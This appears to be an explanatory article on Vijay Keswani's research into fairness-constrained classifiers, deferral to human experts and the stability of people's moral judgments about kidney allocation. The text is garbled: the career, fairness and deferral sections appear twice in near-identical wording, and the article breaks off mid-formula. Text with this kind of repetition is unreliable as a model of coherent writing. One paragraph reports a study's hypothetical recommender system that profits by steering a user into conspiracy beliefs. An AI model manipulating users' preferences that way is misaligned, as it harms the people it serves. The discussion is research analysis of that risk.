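# Vijay Keswani on Eliciting and Modeling Human Moral Judgments for AI Decisions

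## How did Vijay Keswani come to study human moral judgment?

Vijay Keswani is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi who studies how people's moral judgments might guide the decisions of AI systems. He elicits people's views about what is right and builds models to predict their judgments in cases they never saw. His main test case is deciding which of two patients should receive a single kidney. His regular co-authors are the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg at Duke University, and the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon University. Keswani came to the subject from algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people, and from research on when a machine should hand a case to a human.

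### Career

Keswani earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at IIT Kanpur between 2011 and 2016. After a year as a product engineer, he started a doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne. He moved to Yale in 2019 and completed his doctorate there in statistics and data science in 2023. His adviser was L. Elisa Celis. His dissertation, *Algorithmic Decision-Making with Stakeholder Participation*, is about building user feedback and domain experts' knowledge into automated decisions. He also did two research internships at Amazon and held fellowships at Yale Law School and at Yale's institute for social and policy studies.

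In 2023 Keswani became a postdoctoral associate at Duke, with ties to the philosophy department and the Kenan Institute for Ethics, and began studying moral judgment there. The papers from that project acknowledge funding from OpenAI and Duke. He has since moved to IIT Delhi, so copies of his homepage that still place him at Duke are out of date. IIT Delhi's *Assistant Professor* page has an entry for him from December 2025, and in early 2026 he taught a course there called *Responsible AI*, which covers fairness, alignment and participation. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, a 2025 paper on modeling moral decisions by Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, also lists him at IIT Delhi.

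### Fairness as a constraint

A classifier is a rule that gives each case a yes or a no, such as whether an applicant gets a loan. It learns from past data, and ordinary training doesn't prevent it from giving far more yeses to one group than to another. One remedy is to search for the most accurate classifier among those that meet some condition on how the groups fare. By 2018 there were many such conditions, and nearly every one had its own algorithm. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018), which Keswani wrote with Celis, Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi, set out to replace these algorithms with a single "meta-algorithm" that takes the condition as an input.

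The condition limits how much a relevant rate, such as the share of each group that the classifier selects, can differ between groups. The lowest group's rate divided by the highest must be at least a threshold τ between 0 and 1, where 1 would require equal rates. If a lender approves 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the 0.8 threshold in the "80% rule" for disparate impact. Raising the women's rate to 40% or cutting the men's rate to 37.5% would satisfy the constraint equally well.

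The rate can also be something other than selection. In a medical setting, one might care about the false discovery rate, which is the share of healthy people among those in a group whom the classifier flags as ill. These healthy people may get treatment they don't need.

Ratio constraints are generally non-convex, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable solutions can be unacceptable, so standard optimization methods lose their guarantees. Celis and her co-authors replaced the ratio with a series of fixed bands. For a small tolerance ε, the first problem requires every group's rate to lie between 0 and ε/τ, the second between ε and 2ε/τ, the third between 2ε and 3ε/τ, and so on, for about τ/ε problems in all. They solved each problem for the most accurate classifier whose rates fit the band, then kept the one with the fewest errors.

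This works because the best classifier that meets the ratio must fit into one of the bands. Its lowest rate falls between two multiples of ε, and its highest rate can't exceed the lowest divided by τ, which is how the method sets the top of the band. The search therefore never returns a classifier less accurate than that one, but the bands loosen the constraint slightly. With τ = 0.8 and ε set too high, at 0.1, the fourth band runs from 30% to 50%, which allows the unfair lender above. With ε = 0.01, the value in the paper's experiments, there are 80 bands, and if one group has a 50% approval rate, every other group's rate must be at least 39%.

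Without any constraint, the most accurate rule is to predict yes whenever the probability of a true yes is above one half. For each banded problem, the best rule still compares a score with a cutoff, but it adjusts each case's score according to how likely the person is to belong to each group. A computer can find the sizes of these adjustments efficiently by solving a convex problem. This approach also handles false discovery rates, which earlier methods with guarantees could not. These rates are fractions whose denominator depends on the classifier, but once the bounds of the band are fixed numbers, multiplying through by the denominator gives a linear constraint.

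Nobody knows the true distribution of the data, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample. The worse the estimate is, the weaker the guarantees on both accuracy and fairness become. The comparison is also with the best classifier under a slightly stricter constraint.

On the Adult dataset, which holds census-style records of 45,222 people and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the unconstrained classifier was right 83% of the time and had a selection ratio between the sexes of 0.33. The constrained classifier raised the ratio to 0.89 with 77% accuracy, a loss of accuracy that is perhaps tolerable. Constraining both selection and false discoveries lowered accuracy to 44%, worse than a coin flip. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the algorithm achieved a false discovery ratio of only about 0.80, while a rival method reached 0.98. The paper attributes this to a poor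 estimate of the distribution, an explanation consistent with its theorem.

All of this assumes that the data record each person's group correctly. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. If each group label has flipped to another with a known probability, its method estimates the true rates from the observed ones and constrains those estimates, with provable bounds on accuracy and fairness. In practice, someone has to estimate the flipping probabilities first.

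### Handing cases to people

At Amazon, Keswani turned to systems in which people make some of the decisions. In *deferral*, a system hands a case to a human expert instead of deciding it. Most earlier methods assumed a single, unchanging expert. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) allowed for many experts, each good at some kinds of case and possibly biased against some groups. The experts also have information the classifier lacks, since otherwise one could train a better classifier instead.

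The system has two parts. A classifier gives its own probability of a yes. A second component, the deferrer, takes the same input and gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1, with the classifier counting as one more expert. The system multiplies each vote by its weight, adds up the weighted yes votes and answers yes if the total passes one half. Training adjusts both parts together, to minimize a sum:

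α₁ × (the classifier's own loss) + α₂ × (the loss of the weighted vote)

where a loss is a penalty for giving the true answer a low probability. During training, the deferrer's weights move in favor of experts who got the case right.

A classifier trained alone is optimized for all cases, including those an expert will handle anyway. Joint training lets it specialize. The paper illustrates this with 1,000 artificial data points in three clusters. A straight line can separate the labels in the first cluster. In the other two, the labels are random with respect to the features, but one expert knows the answers in the second cluster and another knows them in the third. The joint system got every test case right. A classifier alone got 67%, and a method from the crowdsourcing literature that treated a ready-made classifier as one more worker got about 83%.

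In practice, an untrained classifier makes random predictions, so the deferrer quickly learns not to use them. Keswani and his co-authors suggest giving the classifier a head start by setting α₂ to zero at first and then increasing it. If the head start is too long, the original problem returns.

The paper addresses bias by changing the training loss. Plain training minimizes average error, so if most of the experts are worse on one group's cases, the average can be low while that group's error is high. One variant weights the groups equally. Another, the minimax variant, minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, and the paper proves that with two groups this never widens the gap in loss between them. A penalty on the weight given to human experts accounts for their cost, so the system consults them only where their help is worth the fee. Training also ignores each expert at random some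 of the time, which keeps the deferrer from overworking the best expert by sending them every case.

The main tests involved spotting offensive language in Twitter posts. The protected attribute was whether a post's dialect was African-American English (AAE), as predicted by another program. The first test used about 25,000 posts and 20 simulated experts, three quarters of whom were less accurate on AAE posts. In the second, 170 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labeled 1,471 posts, with about ten workers labeling each post.

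| Experts | System | Accuracy overall | Non-AAE posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Classifier only | 89% | 86% | 96% |
| Simulated | Joint system | 92% | 89% | 97% |
| Simulated | Joint, minimax | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Real workers | Classifier only | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| Real workers | Joint system | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Real workers | Joint, minimax | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The fairness variant worked as intended with simulated experts, but the results with real people were less clear. Both groups gained from the joint system, yet the gap between them stayed at four points and changed direction, and the minimax variant had no effect on it. The differences are about as large as the standard errors, so I wouldn't read much into the reversal.

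## How did Vijay Keswani come to study human moral judgment?

Vijay Keswani is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi who studies how people's moral judgments might guide the decisions of AI systems. He asks people what they think is right in particular cases and builds models that predict their judgments in cases they never saw. His main test case is deciding which of two patients should get a single kidney. His regular co-authors are the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg at Duke University, and the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon University. Keswani came to the subject from algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people, and from research on when a machine should hand a case to a human.

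### Career

Keswani earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at IIT Kanpur between 2011 and 2016. After a year as a product engineer, he started a doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne, moved to Yale in 2019, and completed it there in statistics and data science in 2023. His adviser was L. Elisa Celis. His dissertation, *Algorithmic Decision-Making with Stakeholder Participation*, is about incorporating user feedback and domain experts' knowledge into automated decisions. He also did two research internships at Amazon and held a fellowship at Yale Law School.

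In 2023 Keswani went to Duke as a postdoctoral associate and began his studies of moral judgment there. The papers from that project acknowledge funding from OpenAI and Duke. IIT Delhi's *Assistant Professor* page has an entry for him from December 2025, and his course *Responsible AI*, on fairness, alignment and participation, ran there in early 2026. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on modeling moral decisions, also lists him at IIT Delhi. Copies of his homepage that still place him at Duke are out of date.

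### Fairness as a constraint

A classifier is a rule that gives each case a yes or a no, such as whether an applicant gets a loan. It is learned from past data, and ordinary training doesn't prevent it from giving far more yeses to one group than to another. One remedy is to search for the most accurate classifier among those that meet some condition on how the groups fare. By 2018 researchers were using many such conditions and tended to write a new algorithm for each. Celis, Huang, Keswani and Nisheeth Vishnoi (2018) set out in *Classification with Fairness Constraints* to replace these algorithms with a single "meta-algorithm" that takes the condition as an input.

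The condition compares a chosen rate across groups, such as the share of each group that the classifier selects. The lowest group's rate divided by the highest must reach a threshold τ between 0 and 1, where 1 would mean equal rates. If a lender approves 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.6, which fails the 0.8 threshold of the "80% rule" for disparate impact. The lender could satisfy the rule by raising the women's rate to 40% or by cutting the men's rate to 37.5%.

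The rate can also measure something other than selection. In a medical setting, one might care about each group's false discovery rate, which is the share of people the classifier flags as ill who are actually healthy and may get treatment they don't need.

Ratio constraints are hard to optimize under because they are generally non-convex. Roughly, this means a blend of two acceptable solutions can be unacceptable, so standard optimization methods lose their guarantees. Celis and her co-authors got around this by replacing the ratio constraint with a series of problems, each of which limits the rates to a fixed band. For a small tolerance ε, the first problem requires every group's rate to lie between 0 and ε/τ, the second between ε and 2ε/τ, the third between 2ε and 3ε/τ, and so on, for about τ/ε problems in all. They find the most accurate classifier for each band, then keep the one that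 makes the fewest errors.

This works because the most accurate classifier that meets the ratio must fit into one of the bands. Its lowest rate falls between two multiples of ε, and its highest rate can't exceed the lowest divided by τ, which is how the method sets the top of the band. So the search always finds a classifier at least as accurate as that one, though the bands loosen the constraint slightly. With τ = 0.8 and a coarse ε of 0.1, the fourth band runs from 30% to 50%, and the lender above passes. With ε = 0.01, the value in the paper's experiments, there are 80 bands, and if one group has a 50% approval rate, every other group must reach at least 39%.

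Without constraints, the most accurate rule is to answer yes whenever the probability of a true yes is above one half. In each banded problem, the best rule still compares a score with a cutoff, but it first corrects the score. For selection rates, the correction depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group. A computer can find the sizes of the corrections efficiently by solving a convex problem. This approach also handles false discovery rates, which earlier methods with guarantees could not. A false discovery rate is a fraction whose denominator depends on the classifier, but the ends of the band are fixed numbers, so multiplying through by the denominator gives a linear constraint.

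The true distribution of the data is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample. The guarantees on accuracy and fairness both weaken by an amount that depends on the estimate's error. The comparison is also with the best classifier under a slightly stricter constraint.

On the Adult dataset, which holds demographic records of 45,222 people and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the unconstrained classifier was right 83% of the time and had a selection ratio between the sexes of 0.33. The constrained one reached a ratio of 0.89 with 77% accuracy, which is perhaps a tolerable loss. When selection and false discoveries were constrained at once, accuracy fell to 44%, worse than a coin flip. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal offenders, the algorithm reached a false discovery ratio of only about 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a rival method. Celis and her co-authors attributed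 this to a poor estimate of the distribution, which is consistent with their theorem.

All of this assumes that the data record each person's group correctly. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and lets each group label flip to another with a known probability. Its method uses these probabilities to estimate the true rates from the observed ones, then constrains the estimates, and it still has provable bounds on accuracy and fairness. In practice, someone has to estimate the flipping probabilities first.

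### Handing cases to people

At Amazon, Keswani turned to systems in which people make some of the decisions. In *deferral*, a system hands a case to a human expert instead of deciding it. Most earlier methods assumed one expert who never changes. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) allowed for many experts, each good at some kinds of cases and possibly biased against some groups. The experts also have information that the classifier lacks, so training a classifier to imitate them would usually fail.

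The system has two parts. A classifier gives its own probability of a yes. A second component, the deferrer, takes the same input and gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1, with the classifier counting as one more expert. The system multiplies each vote by its weight and answers yes if the weighted yes votes add up to more than one half. Training adjusts both parts together, to minimize a sum:

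α₁ × (the classifier's own loss) + α₂ × (the loss of the weighted vote)

where a loss is a penalty for giving the true answer a low probability. Each training step favors the experts who got the case right over those who got it wrong.

They are trained together because a classifier trained alone is fitted to do reasonably well on every case, including those an expert will handle anyway. The paper illustrates this with 1,000 artificial data points in three clusters. A straight line can sort the first cluster. In the other two, the features don't predict the labels, but one expert knows the answers in the second cluster and another knows them in the third. The joint system got every test case right. A classifier alone got 67%, and a method from the crowdsourcing literature that treated a ready-made classifier as one more worker got about 83%.

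An untrained classifier's predictions are almost random, so the deferrer learns to give them little weight. Keswani and his co-authors therefore suggest giving the classifier a head start by setting α₂ to zero at first and then increasing it. If the head start is too long, the original problem returns.

Plain training can produce bias because it minimizes average error, which can be low even when the error for one group is high. One variant weights each group equally in the loss. Another, the minimax variant, minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, and with two groups, the gap in loss between them is provably no larger than under plain training. To account for cost, training penalizes the weight given to human experts. To avoid overworking the best expert, it also ignores each expert at random some of the time, which keeps the deferrer from sending everything to that person.

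The main tests involved spotting offensive language in Twitter posts. The protected attribute was dialect, meaning whether another program had predicted that a post was in African-American English (AAE). The first test used about 25,000 posts and 20 simulated experts, three quarters of whom were less accurate on AAE posts. In the second, 170 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labeled 1,471 posts, with about ten workers labeling each post.

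| Experts | System | Accuracy overall | Non-AAE posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Classifier only | 89% | 86% | 96% |
| Simulated | Joint system | 92% | 89% | 97% |
| Simulated | Joint, minimax | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Real workers | Classifier only | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| Real workers | Joint system | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Real workers | Joint, minimax | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The fairness variant worked as intended with simulated experts, but the results with real people were less clear. Both groups gained from the joint system, but the four-point gap between them reversed without shrinking, and the minimax variant did not change it. The standard errors are two to five points, so the reversal may be due to chance. A plain majority vote of the workers on each post was right about 87% of the time, no worse than the trained system. When the system had to pick a limited committee,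 it needed around 60 people to match the classifier alone. This is probably because each worker had labeled only 50 to 100 posts, too few to show who was good at what, though the workers' overall accuracy varied widely, from 38% to 98%.

Those percentages depend on "gold" labels from an earlier dataset. Often no such labels exist, and the only data are decisions by the same fallible people the system is supposed to choose between. If most of them share a bias, a system that learns from their labels will rate the biased people as reliable. In *Designing Closed-Loop Models for Task Allocation*, Keswani, Celis and colleagues (2023) start the training from weak prior information about which people suit which tasks. This might be that a person speaks the dialect of the post, and it only has to be good enough to point the first assignments in a useful direction. They report better allocation on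 synthetic data and on a task of detecting toxic posts, even with biased labelers.

Research on deferral has moved on since these papers. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the experts can be advanced pretrained models as well as human specialists. A learning method can't easily minimize the number of wrong decisions directly, so it minimizes a smoother substitute, and the paper mainly looks for substitutes where doing well provably means doing well on the real objective. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) gives evidence, from experiments and theory, that adding experts tends to leave the classifier itself undertrained, which may be related to the problem that the head start was meant to fix. New work such as *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) still cites the 2021 paper.

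### Two patients and one kidney

The deferral work measures experts by their accuracy. Even the closed-loop paper, which has no gold labels to learn from, assumes that a right answer exists. In the fairness papers, τ and the choice of rate come from outside, and the algorithm enforces whatever it receives. In *How Do We Involve People in AI Decision-Making?*, a talk at IIT Delhi, Keswani (2024) complained that technical research of this kind leaves open "whose norms are followed." He proposed asking the people with a stake in the system, and added that the result depends heavily on how one asks. The kidney studies take up the problem of how to ask, in a setting where no dataset holds the correct answer.

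A *moral preference* is a person's judgment about which available action is right when the actions may harm others. *Preference elicitation* means asking people to judge cases in order to learn a model of their preferences. The usual question is a *pairwise comparison*, in which a person chooses between two options, here two patients who need a kidney. Each patient is described by a few features, such as the years of life the transplant would add and the number of people who depend on the patient. After one person has answered enough questions, the researchers look for a model that predicts that person's choices.

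The simplest model starts from a *utility function*, a rule that scores each option, with higher scores preferred. Someone who awards points only for time on the waiting list, and doesn't care about total welfare, still has a utility function in this sense. A linear utility function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a person's weights are 0.1 per life-year gained and 0.5 per dependent. Patient A would gain 25 years and has no dependents, for a score of 2.5. Patient B would gain 20 years and has two dependents, for a score of 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0.

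B scores higher, but people aren't perfectly consistent (their answers can change when the same question comes round again), so the model predicts a probability instead of a fixed choice. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, that probability depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Here the difference is −0.5, and the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38. If both patients had ten more years to live, the chance would stay the same because the difference would not change. If both weights were doubled, the difference would be −1 and the chance would fall to about 0.27. The ratio of the weights shows how much the person cares about one feature relative to the other (one dependent counts for as much as five years of life), and their overall size shows how firmly the person decides. Fitting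 the model means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

How good that fit can get depends on the *hypothesis class*, the set of models that the learning method can choose from. It might be all linear functions, all decision trees, or all neural networks of a certain shape. Cousins and colleagues note that earlier work on moral decisions mostly chose either simple classes, such as the first two, or opaque ones, such as the third. The linear class consists of every possible pair of weights for life-years and dependents, so it can't represent a person who cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many.

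## Do people give the same moral answer when asked again?

Fitting a model to someone's answers makes sense only if that person would give much the same answers next week. Surveys of moral preferences usually question each person once, so they don't show whether answers change. Keswani and his co-authors tested this by asking the same people about the same kidney cases repeatedly.

Earlier work gave reason to doubt that people answer consistently. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people three times, six to eight days apart, to judge the same acts in sacrificial dilemmas, where harming one person would save others. Some of the judgments changed. According to *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), a blog post on the study, these dilemmas did not stand out from other moral questionnaires in this respect, so the changes may not be due to the dilemmas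 being hard by design. In an earlier project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), Rehren had found that shifts in judgment were hard to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons.

### How often answers change

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two small studies of up to ten sessions. Each session had 60 pairwise comparisons, including six that appeared in every session.

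*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025; published at the AAAI conference in 2026) reports a study with more people and fewer sessions. The researchers recruited 1,410 people for five sessions, about two days apart on average, and analyzed data from the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Six cases appeared twice in every session. The researchers randomized the order of the features and the side of the screen each patient appeared on, so that people wouldn't recognize a repeated case.

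In the easiest of these cases, nearly every feature favored the same patient. This is one of the harder ones:

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 3 |
| Past violent crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 1 |
| Weight | Obese | Normal |
| Life-years gained | 10 | 10 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 5 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 20 | 20 |
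| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 5% | 5% |

Someone who always puts children first will choose B every time, but someone who also considers crimes has to weigh three children against two crimes and may choose differently on different days.

*Response stability* is the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer to a repeated case. If someone sees a case ten times and picks A eight times, their response stability is 80%. (One sentence in the larger study's paper describes it as the share of answers that differ from the most frequent one, but the formula counts those that match it.) In the first paper, the easy cases were about 99% stable, so people were evidently reading the questions. The three controversial cases in Study Two were 86–88% stable. In the larger study, people gave a different answer from their usual one 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case.

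These figures make people sound more consistent than they are. Suppose someone picks A with probability 0.8 each time they see a case, independently of their earlier answers. A researcher who asked them about the same case twice would get one A and one B 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

The score also can't fall below 50%, and chance pushes it higher when there are few showings. Someone who tosses a coin at each of six showings, the number in three sessions of the larger study, will score about 66% on average. The score doesn't depend on the order of the answers either. Eight A's followed by two B's score 80%, as do eight A's with two B's scattered among them, though the first might be a change of mind and the second looks more like slips.

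### Does the rule behind the answers change?

The few flipped answers matter more because the models learned from different sessions also differed. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of cases, while models from different people agreed on 73–75%. By this measure, people resembled their earlier selves only slightly more than they resembled strangers.

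Two models fitted to the same person's answers would disagree somewhat even if the person never wavered, because sixty answers don't determine the person's weights exactly and most of the questions differ from session to session. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated a person who follows a fixed rule and put the answers through the same procedure. The simulated person's models agreed 88% of the time, so the 80% for real people should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. About 12 of the 20 points of disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore have appeared anyway. The other 8 are still more than half the gap in agreement between the simulated person and a pair of strangers.

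The larger study's measure of *model stability* also compares predictions, here on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and then corrects for agreement by luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means the two models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the first paper's 80% becomes 0.6 and its 88% benchmark becomes 0.76.

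Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. (The text calls this correlation positive, but the statistic and the figure both show a decline.) The effect is weak, but it's some of the better evidence that people's rules changed over time, because noise alone should disrupt sessions a day apart as much as sessions a week apart.

### Why answers change

In both papers, answers were less stable when the person's own fitted model gave the two patients similar scores or when the decision was otherwise hard. People also tended to take longer on the cases where their answers changed, so haste doesn't explain the changes.

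People also judge close calls inconsistently outside morality. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. Their judgments that one response was "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments.

Keswani and colleagues also found that people gave less stable answers when their fitted models spread importance over many features. They measured this spread by entropy, which is zero when a single feature decides everything and highest when all eight count equally. In their regression, response stability is about 24 percentage points lower at the highest entropy than at zero. They concluded that instability is not just "random noise," because it correlates with the difficulty of the case and the complexity of the person's decision process.

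I don't think this follows. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose weights never change will still choose the lower-scoring patient 48% of the time when the scores are 0.1 apart, and only 5% when they are 3 apart. So noise alone would make close calls the least stable. Noise could also produce the link with complexity. When someone answers erratically, a model fitted to 60 answers will tend to fit accidental patterns and give some weight to features the person never considered.

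The larger study's design can help separate noise from moral change, because each repeated case appeared twice within a session of about 22 minutes. If people contradict themselves as often within a session as across a week, few of the changed answers can come from new moral views. The response stability score combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, but the data are public, so someone could compare the two.

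To look for different kinds of change, Keswani and his co-authors split the 404 people at the median of response stability and again at the median of model stability. This gave four groups:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simple models that became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More complex models that also became simpler |
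| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Complex models that changed little |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most complex models, with large shifts in the features' importance |

They proposed an explanation for each pattern. People with stable answers came to rely more on the feature they already considered most important. Those with unstable answers but stable models kept weighing many features in much the same way, and perhaps changed their answers because they had so much to weigh. People whose answers and models were both unstable either treated each case on its own or answered somewhat at random. They answered faster than the second group, which suggests they deliberated less.

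The groups are rough, partly because a median split puts about half the people in the unstable category however consistent everyone is. The score used for the model split adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, and the paper doesn't explain how it treats the 272 people who completed only three or four. If their sums had fewer terms, some may count as unstable because they left early. Session number and total shift have a correlation of 0.74 in the last group, which is presented as evidence of large shifts, but the total is a running sum of squared changes, so it can only go up. The comparison with the other groups, whose totals rose less, is more informative.

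### Instability and prediction errors

Keswani and his co-authors then tested how well AI models could predict each group's answers. They trained two kinds of small neural network on one person's answers at a time, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers pooled together. With one of the networks, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The other network gave similar results. With GPT-2 the gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 was less accurate than the networks for every group.

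Some error gap was inevitable, since inconsistent answers are harder for any model to predict. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a model that has learned all their usual answers will still be wrong 20% of the time. For someone who is 95% consistent, such a model will be wrong 5% of the time. The error rates differ by 15 points even though neither person's moral views have changed, so the error gap doesn't show that an AI was aligned with an outdated preference.

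A better test is whether a model gets worse over time, because steady noise would keep the error rate high without making it rise. For the least stable group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training for models trained on session 1, 3 or 4, and the result for session 2 fell just short of significance. The rise was small. For models trained on session 1, a tenfold increase in the number of questions since training added at most about three points. The most stable group's models also got slightly worse, which fits with their gradual simplification.

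The analysis includes only 404 (29%) of the 1,410 people who started the study, and only 132 completed all five sessions. People who return for several sessions and pass every attention check are probably more careful than average, so the study probably understates how much a typical respondent's answers change. The participants were also laypeople judging imaginary patients over a few days. Doctors might be more consistent, and anyone's views might change more over several years.

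In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) found that methods that choose each question based on earlier answers are viable only when the instability in people's answers is relatively small.

### Which preference should an AI follow?

If someone's moral preferences change, an AI could follow the latest ones, the earlier ones, some combination, or none of them. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice depends on why the preferences changed.

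A person might stop counting past crimes because they have decided, after many cases, that crimes shouldn't matter, or because they are tired by the fourth session. If they thought it over and changed their mind, their later answers are the better guide, and a learning method can give recent choices more weight. If they were tired, the better guide is their earlier answers, from when they were still considering everything. The data could look identical in both cases, since the person's model would become simpler over time, as happened in the two groups with stable answers.

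One result slightly favors fatigue or habit over the explanation that people deliberately dropped features. At the end of the fifth session, people scored how much each feature had influenced them. In the groups with stable answers, these scores matched the models fitted to their choices less closely than in the other groups, probably because people reported using more features than their choices reflected. Someone who had deliberately dropped a feature would have less reason to report it. However, the difference was only borderline significant, and two other comparisons of reports with choices found no difference between the groups.

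When an answer changes because of noise, the person's underlying preference has stayed the same, and the task is to recover it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose a training method that does this by adding to the Bradley–Terry model a probability that the recorded preference has flipped. That probability can vary from one comparison to the next.

If a person is indifferent because they think two patients have an equal claim, their answers will flip, but there is no hidden answer to recover. The kidney survey gave people only two buttons, so they had to pick someone. A "no preference" option would let them report a tie, and a lottery could then decide without going against their views. Some people who waver may be torn rather than indifferent, though. One way to tell is to give one patient an extra year of life, which should lead an indifferent person to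 choose that patient but may leave a torn person undecided.

Keswani and his co-authors suggest showing more cases to people whose preferences haven't formed yet and following the views they arrive at. For people who prefer to weigh each case afresh, the researchers suggest using their current preferences and pointing out the inconsistencies.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make a related distinction for the ratings used to train chatbots. They argue that better noise models aren't enough, because some answers don't reflect any preference. In one dataset, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as lacking any real preference and 14 as preferences that people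 constructed on the spot. They relied heavily on the content to tell these apart, so the split is partly a matter of definition. These figures also don't show how common such answers are among all ratings.

They propose excluding answers that have no preference behind them, or giving those answers less weight. This can change the result. In a second dataset, the more consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful, by about 13 points out of 100, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Exclusion may also skew results in the kidney data. The people with the least stable answers and models also had the most complex models, so leaving them out would favor those who decide by one or two features. The AI could also lose the views of people whose answers changed because they were weighing a hard case carefully.

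Always following a person's latest preference is also a problem when an AI can influence that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, showing him conspiracy theories lowers its score at first, but it makes up the difference once he believes them. Scoring everything by his initial preferences avoids this, but if he starts out as a believer, the system has an incentive to keep him one. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing. The kidney surveys don't test this risk because no AI was trying to influence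 the participants.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes common training methods for optimizing against a "static snapshot" of preferences while users and the world change. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), reject the search for the right snapshot. They argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including by answering questions, and that alignment should govern how AI influences this process. On this view, answering 300 kidney comparisons may help create the simple rule a person ends up with. That is plausible for the groups whose models became simpler, but a hospital with one kidney to allocate would still need to know which of the person's answers to use.

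Keswani and his co-authors think that choices alone, even over many sessions, can't show why a person's answers changed. They recommend also asking people for their reasons and for feedback on what the AI should aim at. Those reasons can change too, since people sometimes change their minds while explaining a decision.

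## Does letting an algorithm choose the questions help it learn moral preferences?

In the larger kidney study, a computer drew most of the comparisons at random. For someone who favors patients with more life-years to gain and more dependents, one patient is ahead on both in nearly half of random pairs, so the answer doesn't show how the person weighs the two factors against each other. In *active learning*, the algorithm instead picks each question based on how informative the answer is likely to be. This can reduce the number of questions needed, but it relies on the earlier answers being a good guide to the person's preferences.

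### How the algorithm picks a question

The program repeatedly shows the person two patients, records the choice, refits its model to all the answers so far and picks the next pair. In their 2024 paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues compared two rules for picking the pair. Under both rules, the program rates 1,000 random candidate pairs at each step and uses the best one.

The boundary rule, which Tong and Koller proposed in 2001, picks the pair of patients whose scores under the current model are closest to equal. Suppose one dependent currently seems to be worth five life-years. The next question will then be a trade close to that rate, such as 20 years and no dependents against 10 years and two dependents. If the person picks the first patient, a dependent is probably worth less than five years to them, and the next question tests a lower rate. If the true rate lies between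 0 and 16 years and the person makes no mistakes, four well-placed questions can narrow it to a one-year range.

The other rule is Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2011. It keeps a probability distribution over possible models instead of a single best guess, and picks the pair with the highest value of

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true model were known

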